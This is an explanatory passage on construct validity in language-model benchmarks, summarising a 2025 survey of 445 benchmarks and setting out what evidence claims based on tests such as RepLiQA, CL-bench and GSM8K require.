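Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

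Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability being tested precisely, testing its parts separately and measuring the effect of any other skills the task needs. For RepLiQA, this would mean separate scores for finding answers and for recognising unanswerable questions. CL-bench could test its format rules on very easy content to show how often a model fails on format alone.

They also recommend an error analysis to show whether failures come from the ability being tested. In their worked example, they judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Anyone building a reading test should be equally careful about what they claim a score shows.

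| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model had not memorised the answers | Documents newer than its training data and a closed-book score near the baseline |
| The model used the document | A much higher score with the document than without it, on the same questions |
| Model A is better than model B on this test | The same questions for both, error bars, and the same order under a second reasonable marking rule |
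| Familiarity inflates an older test's scores | Matched new questions, and no drop for models that never saw the old ones |
| The model reads well in everyday use | Realistic documents, human scores for comparison, and agreement with results from real work |

RepLiQA can support a claim such as "GPT-4o answered factual questions using unfamiliar 1,000-word English articles". To claim more, a builder needs results from outside the test. For example, a company choosing a chatbot could give several models a test built on invented documents, along with 200 questions its staff have asked about its manuals. If the two sets of questions rank the models differently, the company should go by the staff's questions.
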